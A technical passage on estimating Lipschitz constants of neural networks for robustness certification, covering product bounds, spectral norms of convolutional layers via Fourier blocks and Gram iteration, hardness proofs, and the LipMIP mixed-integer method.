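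For wide layers even the separate searches take too long, so Scaman and Virmaux used a greedy heuristic that looks for the best gates by gradient ascent. Gradient ascent can stop short of the maximum, so the result may be below the true SeqLip bound, with no proof that it is above the Lipschitz constant. On the 10-layer network it gave 2,463.36, slightly below the 2,463.44 from the exhaustive search. For the largest layers they also kept only the top 200 singular values, which can lower the result further. Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020), in *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization*, start from the same problem with free gates but bound its maximum from above.

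In 2018, Scaman and Virmaux used AutoLip to calculate a product bound of 36.2 million for AlexNet, an early deep image classifier. With that bound, even a margin of 10 gives a certified l2 radius of only about 0.0000002. Their Greedy SeqLip estimate was 5.45 million, which is not a proven bound and would be too large to be useful for certification even if it were. They could not tell whether AlexNet's true constant was anywhere near either figure. These results show how fast the product grows with depth. Semidefinite programs have since produced tighter bounds for smaller networks.

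### Two different gaps

The estimates by Tsuzuku and colleagues in the last section separated two gaps. The first is between the computed bound and the true global constant, and a better algorithm can narrow it. The second, which no global bound can narrow, is between the global constant and the slopes near the input being certified. In the example network, the first gap is a factor of 3, and the second is infinite on the plateau.

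The first gap can be very large even in random, untrained networks. *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) studies ReLU networks with zero biases and random weights on a scale common at the start of training. If the layers are wide enough, a network with d inputs and L hidden layers has a true l2 constant of √(d · ln(eL)), up to a fixed factor. Going from one hidden layer to eleven multiplies this expression by 1.84. Each added layer has a random square matrix with a spectral norm of about 2√2, so the same ten layers multiply the product bound by about 33,000.

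Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, estimated both gaps for a small trained classifier with two inputs. The product bound was 389.1. The largest slope among a million points spread over the input square was 144.2, and the largest at any training point was 135.8. The first gap was therefore a factor of about 2.7, and the second was only 6% at the steepest training point. Khromov and Singh explain that the network is steepest near its decision boundary, which runs close to some of the training data. The second gap would be wider at a typical training point, where the network is less steep.

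For ResNet50, a much deeper image classifier, the product bound was about 40 orders of magnitude above the largest slope at any of 200,000 ImageNet images. Nobody knows where in that range the true constant lies, so the comparison doesn't separate the bound's looseness from the effect of steeper inputs missing from the sample. To look for steeper places, Khromov and Singh blended the 1,000 images with the largest slopes in a related network, ResNet18. The slopes at the blends were typically less than twice as large. Nearly all of the excess is therefore probably looseness in the bound, but blends of photographs are a small part of the input space, and the network could be far steeper elsewhere.

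### How training changes the first gap

Ordinary training makes networks steeper, but it doesn't necessarily make the product bound looser. Khromov and Singh also followed two simpler networks through ordinary training and described the upper and lower bounds as rapidly drifting apart, which is true of their difference but not of their ratio. In the network of width 256, the product bound grew 66-fold and the lower bound, the largest slope at the training points, grew 63-fold, so the ratio hardly changed. At width 65,536, the product bound grew 10-fold and the largest slope 40-fold, so the ratio fell to a quarter of its initial value.

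Kuang and colleagues explain that the first gap can vary so much because the product bound depends on the weights, and very different weights can compute the same function. In the example network, replacing ReLU(x) with ReLU(100x)/100 leaves every output unchanged but raises the product bound from 3 to about 141. The training loss depends only on the outputs, so ordinary training does not directly favor the version with the smaller bound.

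Some of this slack can be removed after training. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained on MNIST handwritten digits, Kuang and colleagues searched for the rescaling of neurons that gave the smallest product bound. This lowered the bound from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds without changing the function the network computes. ECLipsE, a fast method related to the semidefinite ones, gave a bound of 17.88 but took almost five minutes. Rescaling alone achieved just over half of ECLipsE's reduction.

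Adding the product bound to the training loss as a penalty should remove more of the gap between the bound and the true constant. Kuang and colleagues prove this for a simplified case, a stack of square matrices whose product must be the identity. The true constant and the smallest possible product bound are both 1. A stack reaches that minimum exactly when every matrix stretches all directions equally, so minimizing the product bound closes the gap completely. For ReLU networks, they suggest but don't prove that a network with many more weights than it needs usually has some way to lower the bound while barely changing its function. Neurons that are off at every input are a clear example. The composition ReLU(−1000 · ReLU(1000x)) is always zero, but its product bound is a million. The ordinary loss has zero gradient there, so it doesn't change these weights, while a penalty on their norms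 shrinks them.

Newhouse and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one with limits on its weight norms and one without. Both classified about 45% of clean images correctly, but the product bound was 15.2 for the constrained network and 7,618.8 for the unconstrained one. The constrained network also kept more of its accuracy under attack, so its true Lipschitz constant was probably lower too, in which case a tighter bound explains only part of the 500-fold difference. On MNIST, Kuang and colleagues trained ReLU networks with a penalty that held the product bound to targets between 10 and 100, and test accuracy stayed above 98% at every target.

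## Computing the norm of a convolutional layer

Computing the product bound requires the spectral norm of every layer. For a fully connected layer, this is the largest singular value of the stored weight matrix. For a convolutional layer, only a small kernel is stored, and the matrix it defines is usually too large to store.

### The matrix behind a convolution

A convolution slides its kernel along the input and computes the same weighted sum at every position. Take the kernel (1, 2, 1) and an input of four numbers. Each output is twice the number at its own position plus the two neighbours. At the ends one neighbour is missing, so the layer needs a padding rule. Zero padding replaces the missing number with 0, and circular padding takes it from the opposite end. With zero padding, the layer multiplies its input by the matrix with rows

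(2, 1, 0, 0), (1, 2, 1, 0), (0, 1, 2, 1), (0, 0, 1, 2).

For the kernel (1, 2, 1) and an input of length 4, the matrix for circular padding is the zero-padding matrix with a 1 added in the top right and bottom left corners. Its spectral norm is 4, and it reaches this norm on the input (1, 1, 1, 1), which it maps to (4, 4, 4, 4). With zero padding, the same input maps to (3, 4, 4, 3), and the spectral norm is 2 + 2cos 36°, or about 3.62.

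An image layer has two spatial dimensions and several channels, such as the three colours of a photograph. Its kernel holds an h-by-w filter for each pair of an input and an output channel, so it has c_out × c_in × h × w weights. The full matrix repeats these weights along its diagonals and is zero elsewhere. For a typical first layer on ImageNet images, *Fantastic Four* (Singla and Feizi, 2019) gives a kernel of 9,408 weights and a matrix of 802,816 rows and 150,528 columns, or about 120 billion entries.

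Several training methods avoided this matrix by reshaping the kernel into a small one with c_out rows and h·w·c_in columns, and using the norm of that. For (1, 2, 1), the reshaped kernel is a single row with norm √6 ≈ 2.45, well below both true values. This norm measures how strongly the input can affect one output position, but each input number feeds three outputs, and a perturbation can affect them all at once. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba, 2024) points out that the reshaped kernel is a submatrix of the full matrix. Its norm therefore never exceeds the true one, so a certificate that relies on it may be false.

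### One small block per frequency

*The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (Sedghi, Gupta and Long, 2018) gives an exact method for circular padding. A circular convolution changes a wave's height and phase but not its frequency. The kernel's discrete Fourier transform gives one complex number per frequency, which describes this change. The Fourier transform preserves angles, and it preserves lengths up to a constant scale factor, so working with frequencies does not change the singular values. With one channel, the singular values are therefore the absolute values of the kernel's Fourier coefficients. For the kernel (1, 2, 1) on an input of length 4, they are 2 + 2cos ω at ω = 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, which gives 4, 2, 0 and 2.

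With several channels, each frequency (u, v) of an n-by-n image has a matrix P(u, v) instead of a number. This matrix has c_out rows and c_in columns, and its entry in row c and column d is the Fourier coefficient, at that frequency, of the filter from input channel d to output channel c. The layer's singular values are those of all n² matrices together, so its norm is the largest of their norms.

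Suppose a layer acts on inputs of length 4, with two input channels and one output channel, and applies (1, 2, 1) to one input channel and (−1, 2, −1) to the other. Each filter alone has norm 4, so the combined norm could be as high as √32, or about 5.66. The blocks at the four frequencies are (4, 0), (2, 2), (0, 4) and (2, 2), and the largest of their norms is 4, which is the norm of the layer. No input is amplified by √32 because the two filters respond most strongly to different frequencies.

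For a layer with m input and m output channels on an n-by-n grid, Sedghi and colleagues' method, which they implemented in two lines of Python, takes on the order of n²m²(m + log n) steps. A singular value decomposition of the full matrix takes on the order of n⁶m³ steps, about a million times as many for 64 channels on a 32-by-32 grid.

### Zero padding and stride

Most image networks use zero padding, for which the blocks no longer give the exact norm. Yi (2020) proved in *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* that the zero-padded norm is at most the largest block norm over all frequencies, including those between the grid points that circular padding uses. For the kernel (1, 2, 1), the largest block norm is at frequency 0, which is always on the grid, so the circular norm is an upper bound on the zero-padded norm.

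The frequency response of the kernel (−1, 2, −1) reaches its maximum of 4 at 180°, an angle that a grid of odd length misses. On length 3, the circular norm is 3, but the zero-padded norm is 2 + √2, or about 3.41, so the exact norm under circular padding is not a valid upper bound under zero padding. Yi also showed that the average gap between the circular and zero-padded singular values shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but a small average over thousands of singular values does not rule out a large gap between the largest ones.

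Computing the circular norm at the size of the padded image instead of the original removes the problem, as Runkel, Etmann and colleagues (2021) show in *Depthwise Separable Convolutions Allow for Fast and Memory-Efficient Spectral Normalization*. Padding an image with zeros does not change its Euclidean norm. A circular convolution on the larger grid wraps around only into zeros, and cropping the result to the original size cannot increase its norm. For (−1, 2, −1) on length 3, the padded length is 5 and the bound is 3.62. Runkel and colleagues proved this for depthwise convolutions, which filter each channel separately, but the argument doesn't depend on the number of channels. In the depthwise case, every block is diagonal and the norm is the largest absolute value of any filter's Fourier coefficients. Normalizing the layers this way added only 2% to the training time of MobileNetV2, a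 compact image classifier.

A layer with stride s keeps only every s-th output in each direction. Dropping outputs cannot raise the norm, so a bound for stride 1 remains valid, but it may be nearly twice the true norm. To compute the norm exactly, one can cut the input into s-by-s tiles and treat the s² positions within a tile as separate channels, which turns the layer into an ordinary convolution on a smaller grid. For the kernel (1, 2, 1) with stride 2 and circular padding on an input of length 4, the even and odd positions become two channels. The blocks are (2, 2) and (2, 0), and the norm is √8, or about 2.83, compared with 4 for stride 1. *Existence, Stability and Scalability of Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) still reported that no practical algorithm could list the singular values for strides above 1. Grishina and colleagues credit *Towards Practical Control of Singular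 Values of Convolutional Layers* (2022) with extending the Fourier formula to any stride.

### Bounds from the kernel alone

The Fourier method works through n² blocks, which is slow for large images. Singla and Feizi removed the dependence on n by returning to the reshaped kernel and multiplying by a correction:

norm ≤ √(hw) · min(‖R‖, ‖S‖, ‖T‖, ‖U‖).

T is the reshaped kernel from before, with c_out rows. U has c_in columns and puts all the other dimensions in its rows, while R and S each put one spatial dimension in the rows and the other in the columns. The factor √(hw) comes from the Fourier blocks. Each block is a sum of the kernel's h·w slices, each multiplied by a complex number of absolute value 1. The block therefore equals T times a stack of h·w identity matrices, each multiplied by the corresponding complex number, and this stack has norm √(hw). For the kernel (1, 2, 1), the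 bound is √3 · √6, or 4.24. Singla and Feizi proved the bound for circular padding, and Yi extended it to zero padding.

Grishina and colleagues tightened the bound by replacing the four matrix norms with one tensor norm. This is the largest absolute value of

Σ K(c, d, p, q) · a_c · b_d · x_p · y_q

over all complex unit vectors a, b, x and y. The phases that form a Fourier block factor into one vector for the rows of the filter and one for the columns, with lengths √h and √w. Allowing every x and y, instead of only such phases, can only raise the maximum. The tensor norm times √(hw) is therefore an upper bound, and it is at most √(hw) times the true norm. It is also never worse than Singla and Feizi's bound, because reshaping a tensor into a matrix cannot lower its norm.

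The difference grows with the kernel. On random kernels with 3-by-3 filters, Singla and Feizi's bound was about 1.7 times the true norm, and with 7-by-7 filters about 2.6 times. The tensor bound was between 1% and 13% too high across all the sizes tested. Trained layers, here from a ResNet18 for ImageNet, are less regular:

| Layer (output × input channels, filter) | Stride | Exact norm | Circular norm, stride ignored | Tensor bound | Singla and Feizi |
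|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 3, 7 × 7 | 2 | 8.20 | 15.92 | 14.91 | 28.89 |
| 64 × 64, 3 × 3 | 1 | 5.99 | 6.01 | 8.56 | 9.33 |
| 128 × 64, 3 × 3 | 2 | 2.80 | 4.71 | 3.16 | 6.01 |
| 512 × 256, 3 × 3 | 2 | 5.53 | 9.99 | 5.99 | 11.00 |

In the three strided layers, ignoring the stride loosens the bound more than the tensor approximation does. Singla and Feizi's analysis assumes stride 1, whereas Grishina and colleagues account for the stride by applying the tile construction first and then computing the bound from the resulting kernel.

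These figures do not show that the computed tensor bound can be too small. Computing it requires finding the maximum over four vectors, which is not a convex problem, and Grishina and colleagues use an iterative method that can stop at a local maximum below the true one. They recommend several restarts to make finding the true maximum more likely. If every run misses it, the computed value may no longer bound the layer's norm.

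### Power iteration from below, Gram iteration from above

The same danger affects power iteration, the standard way to compute a matrix norm. The method starts from a vector v, repeatedly replaces it with AᵀAv, and rescales it to unit length. The component along the direction A stretches most grows fastest, so v turns towards that direction and ‖Av‖ tends to the norm of A.

Power iteration can compute the norm of a convolutional layer without forming the layer's matrix A. Running the layer without its bias on an input v gives Av, and automatic differentiation gives AᵀAv as the gradient of ½‖Av‖² with respect to v. Scaman and Virmaux computed the norms of convolutional layers this way. The method handles any padding and stride, but each step takes roughly as long as a forward and a backward pass through the layer, so the time grows with the image size.

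Power iteration on the diagonal matrix diag(2, 1), which has norm 2, gives the estimates 1.58, 1.96 and 1.997 when it starts from (1, 1). The estimates approach 2 from below because the matrix cannot stretch any vector by more than its norm. If the iteration starts from (0, 1), the estimate stays at 1. A random start makes this practically impossible, but a start close to (0, 1) still needs many steps, as does a matrix whose two largest singular values are nearly equal. If the iteration stops early, it returns an underestimate of the norm, which cannot support a certificate because a certificate needs an upper bound.

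Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, approach the norm from above. They begin with the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and also of all squared singular values. It is therefore at least as large as the largest singular value. Replacing G with its Gram matrix G*G, where G* is the conjugate transpose, squares every singular value, and repeating this makes the largest one dominate the sum. If G₁ = G and G_{t+1} = G_t*G_t, the t-th bound is

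B_t = ‖G_t‖_F^(1/2^(t−1)) = (Σ σ_i^(2^t))^(1/2^t).

For diag(2, 1), this gives √5 = 2.236, then 17^(1/4) = 2.031, then 257^(1/8) = 2.001. Every value is a valid upper bound, so one can stop at any point and lose only tightness. The worst case is a matrix whose singular values are all equal. With 64 of them, the first bound is 8 times too large, the sixth is 7% too large and the tenth 0.4%. The entries soon overflow unless the program rescales them at each step and restores the scale at the end. (The guarantee assumes exact arithmetic, and a rigorous certifier must also track the rounding errors.)

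On 100 random matrices of size 2000 by 1000, power iteration underestimated the norm by an average of 3.3% after 10 steps and 0.14% after 100. Gram iteration overestimated it by 0.0007% after 10 steps. Those 10 steps took 1.8 milliseconds, compared with 10 milliseconds for 100 steps of power iteration. Underestimating the norm of each of fifty layers by 3.3% makes their product too low by a factor of more than five. The true Lipschitz constant may still lie below that product, because the product bound is so loose, but this is not guaranteed.

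### Gram iteration on convolutional layers

Gram iteration needs the matrix explicitly, so Delattre and colleagues apply it to the Fourier blocks in parallel and take the largest result. This converges to the circular norm, which may be too low for a zero-padded layer. They report that their bound was always above the reference value on ResNet18, but their own figure for one layer with 128 input and 128 output channels is 4.39, below the 4.41 that power iteration with zero padding had already reached.

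Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024), in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, add a correction for what the grid can miss. The squared Frobenius norm of a block after some Gram steps is a trigonometric polynomial in the frequency. Such a polynomial cannot rise far between closely spaced grid points, and its degree limits how far. For a k-by-k filter with k odd, the corrected bound is

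norm ≤ (1 − α)^(−1/2^t) · B_t, with α = 2^(t+1) · ⌊k/2⌋ / n,

where B_t is now the largest t-th Gram bound over the blocks and α must be below 1.

The published theorems use half this α, which is less than the paper's own inequality for trigonometric polynomials requires. As a result, the bound can be smaller than the true norm. For example, for the 3-by-3 filter formed by the outer product of (−2, 1, −2)/3 with itself, the published formula gives a bound of 1.73 on a 3-by-3 grid with t = 1, but the filter's circular norm is 2.78 on any larger grid of even width.

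With the larger α, the correction is 1.3% for a 3-by-3 filter on a 224-by-224 grid at t = 6. It grows quickly with filter size. For a 7-by-7 filter on the same grid, it is 6% at t = 5, and the formula no longer applies at t = 6. The grid doesn't have to match the image, so a finer grid tightens the bound and a coarser one saves time on large images. For zero padding alone, enlarging the grid by the padding, as Runkel and colleagues do, is simpler and needs no correction factor.

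Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen also apply Gram iteration directly to the kernel, without a Fourier transform. Each step convolves the kernel with a reflected copy of itself, and the bound is the appropriate root of the sum of the absolute values of the entries. For the kernel (1, 2, 1), the first step gives (1, 4, 6, 4, 1), whose sum is 16, so the bound is the square root, 4. The calculation does not depend on the size of the image, so these bounds cannot converge to the zero-padded norm in general, although Delattre and colleagues state that they do. In this example every step gives 4, which is the limit of the norm for very long inputs, while the correct norm for length 4 is 3.62. The bound is still valid, and the gap shrinks as the image grows.

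### Accuracy and time on whole networks

The 2023 paper also multiplied layer bounds into bounds for whole ImageNet classifiers. The table gives each bound as a multiple of the one from 100 steps of power iteration, averaged over 100 runs, with the total running time on a graphics processor:

| Method | ResNet18 | Time | ResNet152 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power iteration, 100 steps | 1 | 0.71 s | 1 | 3.01 s |
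| Fourier blocks, full decomposition | 1.47 | 185 s | 1.92 | 725 s |
| Fourier blocks, 7 Gram steps | 1.47 | 0.039 s | 1.92 | 0.26 s |
| Singla and Feizi | 87.9 | 0.50 s | 83,900 | 2.05 s |

Gram iteration matches the full decomposition in a few ten-thousandths of the time. Singla and Feizi's bound is within a factor of two on most single layers, but the excess factors multiply across layers. In ResNet152, the bound's standard deviation over the runs exceeded its average, which Delattre and colleagues attribute to the power iteration used on the four reshaped matrices. On one layer, the power iteration led to a value of 2.03, below the true norm of 2.05.

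The factor of 1.47 for ResNet18 is harder to explain. In the layer-by-layer measurements, Gram iteration and power iteration differ by less than 1%, and these differences compound to only about 3%. Padding alone therefore cannot explain the rest of the factor, at least in the settings used for those measurements.

Gram iteration is fast but uses a lot of memory, because it stores a block for every frequency. When Grishina and colleagues used the bounds as penalties in training a ResNet18 on small images, Gram iteration ran out of memory, while the tensor bound raised the time per pass through the data only from 141.0 to 143.6 seconds. An occasional underestimate does little harm in a penalty, but a final certificate needs a safe bound. That bound is computed only once, after training, and memory is less of a problem then because the program can process the blocks in batches.

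### Upper bounds that hold with high probability

Some linear maps are available only as a program that multiplies a vector by the matrix A. Gram iteration can't be used on them because it needs the matrix itself, and power iteration gives only lower bounds on the norm. A random vector X with independent standard normal entries can give an upper bound θ‖AX‖, where the constant θ is chosen to limit the probability of failure. The component of X along the direction that A stretches most is a standard normal number ξ, so ‖AX‖ is at least |ξ| times the norm of A. The bound can therefore fail only if |ξ| is below 1/θ, which has probability at most √(2/π)/θ. Setting θ = 16 keeps this probability below 5%.

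Naumov, Rakhuba and colleagues (2025), in *On Upper Bounds for the Matrix Spectral Norm*, get a much smaller multiplier from three matrix-vector products and two independent random vectors:

θ · √( (‖AᵀAX₁‖ / ‖AX₁‖)² + ‖AX₂‖² ).

The first term is a step of power iteration, which is accurate when one singular value dominates. The second is large when many singular values contribute, which is when power iteration is inaccurate. For any matrix, θ = 1.76 keeps the failure probability below 5%, θ = 3.00 below 1% and θ = 6.45 below 0.1%. Taking the largest of three separate random probes, which also uses three products, requires θ = 2.17, 3.70 and 7.98 for the same guarantees.

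These multipliers have to cover the worst possible matrix, and convolutional layers are far from that worst case. On a convolutional layer with norm 1, the 5% estimate exceeded the norm by 25.8 on average. The layer has many singular values of similar size, so ‖AX₂‖ is close to the Frobenius norm, which is about 15 times the spectral norm, even before it is multiplied by θ. Even on matrices with one dominant singular value, the estimate was typically about twice the norm. Overestimating by a factor of two in each of 20 layers makes the product about a million times too large.

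The failure probability also accumulates across layers. If each of 50 layers has a 0.1% chance of an underestimate, the chance of at least one underestimate can approach 5%. The random draw happens once per network, not once per input, so a single bad draw can invalidate the certificates of every image. For ordinary convolutions, Naumov and colleagues' method thus gives a weaker guarantee and a looser bound than Gram iteration on the Fourier blocks.

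## The hardness of exact Lipschitz constants, and exact computation on small networks

Nobody knows how far AlexNet's product bound lies above its true Lipschitz constant, because computing the constant exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer. With two hidden layers, even a rough approximation is NP-hard. Exact methods do finish on networks with a few dozen neurons, so we can use them there to measure the errors of faster methods.

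A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists, but this conjecture, P ≠ NP, is still open.

### One hidden layer

Scaman and Virmaux prove hardness using very simple networks, which have no biases and just add up their hidden neurons:

f(x) = ReLU(w₁·x) + … + ReLU(w_n·x).

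The gradient at x is the sum of the weight vectors w_k of the neurons that are on. If the weight vectors are linearly independent, all 2ⁿ activation patterns occur, because the pre-activations can take any combination of values. The l2 Lipschitz constant is therefore the length of the longest vector obtained by summing a subset of the w_k. For w₁ = (3, 0) and w₂ = (−1, 2), the full sum (2, 2) has length 2.83, but w₁ alone gives the longest vector, so the constant is 3.

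Let σ_k be 1 if neuron k is on and 0 if it is off. The squared length of the sum is then σᵀHσ, where the entry of H in row j and column k is w_j·w_k. H has no negative eigenvalues, so the expression is convex in σ, and its maximum over the cube of all σ with entries between 0 and 1 lies at a corner. Maximizing a convex quadratic over a cube is NP-hard. An instance of this problem can be solved by writing the quadratic as a sum of squares, reading off the weight vectors, building the network and squaring its Lipschitz constant. A fast algorithm for exact Lipschitz constants would therefore give a fast algorithm for the quadratic problem.

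For these networks, the difficulty depends on the norm. The l1 Lipschitz constant is the largest absolute entry of the gradient, and each entry can be maximized separately by switching on only the neurons whose weight for that entry is positive, or only those whose weight is negative. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that the l1 constant remains easy to compute for input-convex networks, which have no negative weights after the first layer. They also prove that if those later weights can have either sign, exact computation is NP-hard in every l_p norm, even with one hidden layer.

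### Approximating the constant

Jordan and Dimakis prove that approximating the Lipschitz constant is hard too, by encoding a graph problem in a network with two hidden layers. The problem is to find the size of the largest independent set, which is a set of vertices no two of which share an edge. The network has one input per vertex, and its first hidden layer limits each input to the range from −1 to 1. The second hidden layer has one neuron per vertex, which turns on only if that vertex's input is close to 1 and the inputs of all its neighbours are close to −1. Two neighbouring vertices can't both have their neurons on, so the vertices whose neurons are on form an independent set.

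The output layer scales these neurons so that each one adds 1 to the l1 norm of the gradient when it is on. For example, suppose the graph has three vertices in a row, each joined to the next. Near the input (1, −1, 1), the first and third neurons are on, with scaled gradients (½, −½, 0) and (0, −½, ½). Their sum is (½, −1, ½), whose l1 norm is 2, the size of the largest independent set. The entries of the gradients never cancel when added, so the l-infinity Lipschitz constant always equals that size. For the l1 constant, Jordan and Dimakis add an input that feeds every neuron of the second hidden layer, so that a single partial derivative equals the size of the set.

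It follows that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate either constant to within a factor of d^(1−c), for any c above zero, where d is the number of inputs. (Jordan and Dimakis also describe d as the size of the whole network. But a dense graph with n vertices has on the order of n² edges, and the network grows with them, so the proof supports this factor only for the number of inputs.)

The published theorem assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic, takes time exponential in the number of variables. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, October 2026). The theorem still holds if it assumes P ≠ NP instead. Its proof uses only the hardness of approximating the largest independent set, and David Zuckerman proved in 2007 that this approximation is NP-hard for the same factors.

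Froese and colleagues give a stronger result with a shorter proof. It is NP-hard to decide whether a network with one hidden layer ever has a positive output, even if all its biases are zero. Passing that output through one more ReLU gives a network with two hidden layers, whose Lipschitz constant is zero if the original output is never positive and positive otherwise. An algorithm that approximates this constant within any multiplicative factor must return zero exactly when the constant is zero, so it would also solve the decision problem. Approximation within any factor is therefore NP-hard, in every l_p norm.

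Unless P = NP, it follows that for any given factor, every polynomial-time upper bound exceeds the true constant by more than that factor on some networks. This worst-case result does not establish how loose a bound is on a trained network.

Lower bounds on the constant are also easier to verify than upper bounds. To prove that the constant is at least K, one can give an input where the gradient's norm is at least K, which is easy to check. A certificate needs an upper bound, and Jordan and Dimakis note that deciding whether the constant is at most K is coNP-complete. Unless NP = coNP, some networks have no short proof of a tight upper bound.

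### Networks with few inputs

In these proofs, the number of inputs grows with the size of the problem. If a network has few inputs, one can list its activation patterns. The n neurons of the first hidden layer cut a d-dimensional input space along n hyperplanes into at most on the order of nᵈ pieces. Within each piece, the pre-activations of the second layer are affine functions of the input, so that layer cuts the piece along hyperplanes again, and later layers do the same. Froese and colleagues give an algorithm that stores the boundaries and the gradient of each piece. The Lipschitz constant is the largest dual norm among these gradients.

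For a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of width n, this takes n^(hd) steps, times a polynomial in the network's size. The example network has only four pieces. One hidden layer of 100 neurons can produce up to 5,051 pieces with two inputs and up to 19 trillion with ten.

An algorithm would scale much better if d affected only a constant factor and not the exponent of n. Complexity theorists call a problem with such an algorithm fixed-parameter tractable. Froese and colleagues prove that computing the Lipschitz constant is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, even with one hidden layer. It is therefore not fixed-parameter tractable unless many other problems that look equally hard are too.

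Their proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a graph whose vertices have k colours contains k mutually connected vertices, one of each colour. The network has one input per colour, whose value selects a vertex by its numerical label. The labels are chosen so that no two pairs of vertices have the same sum, so the sum of two inputs identifies a pair. Narrow spikes in the function test whether each input is close to a label and whether each selected pair has an edge, which makes T = k + k(k−1)/2 tests. One extra input shifts all the others together, so the slopes of all the tests add up along this direction. If the graph contains the k vertices, the Lipschitz constant is at least 8T², and otherwise it is at most 8T² − 8. The network has only k + 1 inputs however large the graph is, so a fixed-parameter algorithm for Lipschitz constants would give one for this graph problem.

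The lower bounds on running time in Froese and colleagues' paper, dated September 2026, depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was refuted a few weeks later. One bound ruled out computing the constant in time N^(o(d)), where N is the size of the network, even with an extra factor that is any function of d. Similar bounds covered approximation with two or more hidden layers, and the dependence on depth when the number of inputs is fixed. Together they implied that listing all the pieces is essentially the best possible method, which is no longer proven. The NP-hardness and W[1]-hardness results don't need the hypothesis. However, the hypothesis also implied that W[1]-hard problems are not fixed-parameter tractable, and this is now a separate conjecture.

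### A single input

Computing the Lipschitz constant of a network with one input is still hard if the network may be deep. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (Li, Liu and You, 2026) proves this as a step towards a result about optimization problems in control engineering. The proof starts from MAX-2SAT, the problem of choosing true-or-false values to satisfy as many clauses as possible from a list, where a clause might be "A or not B".

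The construction uses the tent function ReLU(2x) − 2·ReLU(2x − 1), which rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the unit interval and falls back to 0 on the second. Applying it n times produces a sawtooth with 2ⁿ pieces, one for each assignment of values to n variables. Li and colleagues use such sawtooths to build a signal for each variable, which has a spike of slope 2^(n+1) on the pieces where the variable is true and is flat elsewhere. On each piece, the network combines these signals into one spike for every satisfied clause and adds the spikes. The steepest piece therefore has slope 2^(n+1) times the largest number of clauses that any assignment satisfies. With three variables and at most five clauses satisfiable at once, the Lipschitz constant is 16 × 5 = 80.

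Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the Lipschitz constant of a one-input network within a factor below 22/21 (about 1.048), because MAX-2SAT is hard to approximate. The networks used in this proof get deeper as the number of variables grows. At any fixed depth, listing the network's linear pieces solves the one-input problem in polynomial time.

### LipMIP

Exact computation can still be possible on a particular small network. Jordan and Dimakis do it with LipMIP, which writes the problem as a mixed-integer program and gives it to a standard solver. A mixed-integer program maximizes a linear function subject to linear inequalities, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. LipMIP's program encodes both the forward pass, which determines which neurons are on, and the backward pass, which computes the gradient.

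Each unstable neuron gets a binary variable a, its gate, which is 1 if the neuron is on. If its pre-activation z has limits l and u over the region, the inequalities

l·(1 − a) ≤ z ≤ u·a

force z to be at least zero when a = 1 and at most zero when a = 0. (The inequalities printed in Jordan and Dimakis's appendix mix up the two limits and can exclude inputs that belong to the region.)

Both passes multiply gates by other quantities. In the forward pass, a neuron's output is a·z. In the backward pass, the gate multiplies the derivative that arrives from the next layer. A product y = a·t is not linear, but if t lies between known limits l and u, four linear inequalities describe it exactly:

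l·a ≤ y ≤ u·a and t − u·(1 − a) ≤ y ≤ t − l·(1 − a).

The first pair gives y = 0 when a = 0, and the second gives y = t when a = 1. The limits come from interval arithmetic. The objective is the l1 norm of the gradient for perturbations measured in l-infinity, or its largest absolute entry for perturbations measured in l1. Both are easy to write with linear inequalities and a few more binary variables, but the l2 norm can't be written this way because it is not piecewise linear.

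For inputs within 0.75 of x = 1.5 in the example network, the first neuron is always on and the other two are unstable, so the slope is 1 − a₂ + a₃. The slope would be 2 if the third neuron were on and the second off, but that would require both x ≥ 2 and x ≤ 1. The program excludes this impossible case and returns 1, the exact local constant.

If the gates may take any value between 0 and 1, the program becomes a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. Jordan and Dimakis call this relaxation LipLP. Its maximum is never below the true one, because every solution allowed by the original program is still allowed. In the example, its maximum slope is 1.2, reached at x = 1 with a₂ = 0 and a₃ = 0.2. At x = 1.5, LipLP certifies a radius of 0.5/1.2, or about 0.417, compared with 0.5 for the exact constant. Interval arithmetic on the gates alone would give a slope of 2 and a radius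 of 0.25.

The pairwise certificate needs the Lipschitz constant of each logit difference. LipMIP can compute these constants one at a time or search over the competing classes within a single program. On networks with 100 classes, the first approach averaged 98 seconds and the second 6. Jordan and Dimakis describe the faster result as about 4.5 times looser, but this ratio does not measure looseness, because their formula for the slower approach takes the smallest pairwise constant while the single program finds the largest. A certificate that uses one constant for all classes needs the largest.

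### Kinks that coincide

LipMIP's gates can be either 0 or 1 when a pre-activation is exactly zero, which can make the program return too large a value. For example, 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. The chain rule gives 2 − a₁ − a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are the gates of the two neurons. Away from zero, exactly one gate is on and the slope is correct. At zero, the chain rule treats the gates as independent, and switching both off gives 2. PyTorch returns this wrong slope at zero, and LipMIP would also give 2, since it maximizes over the gate values.

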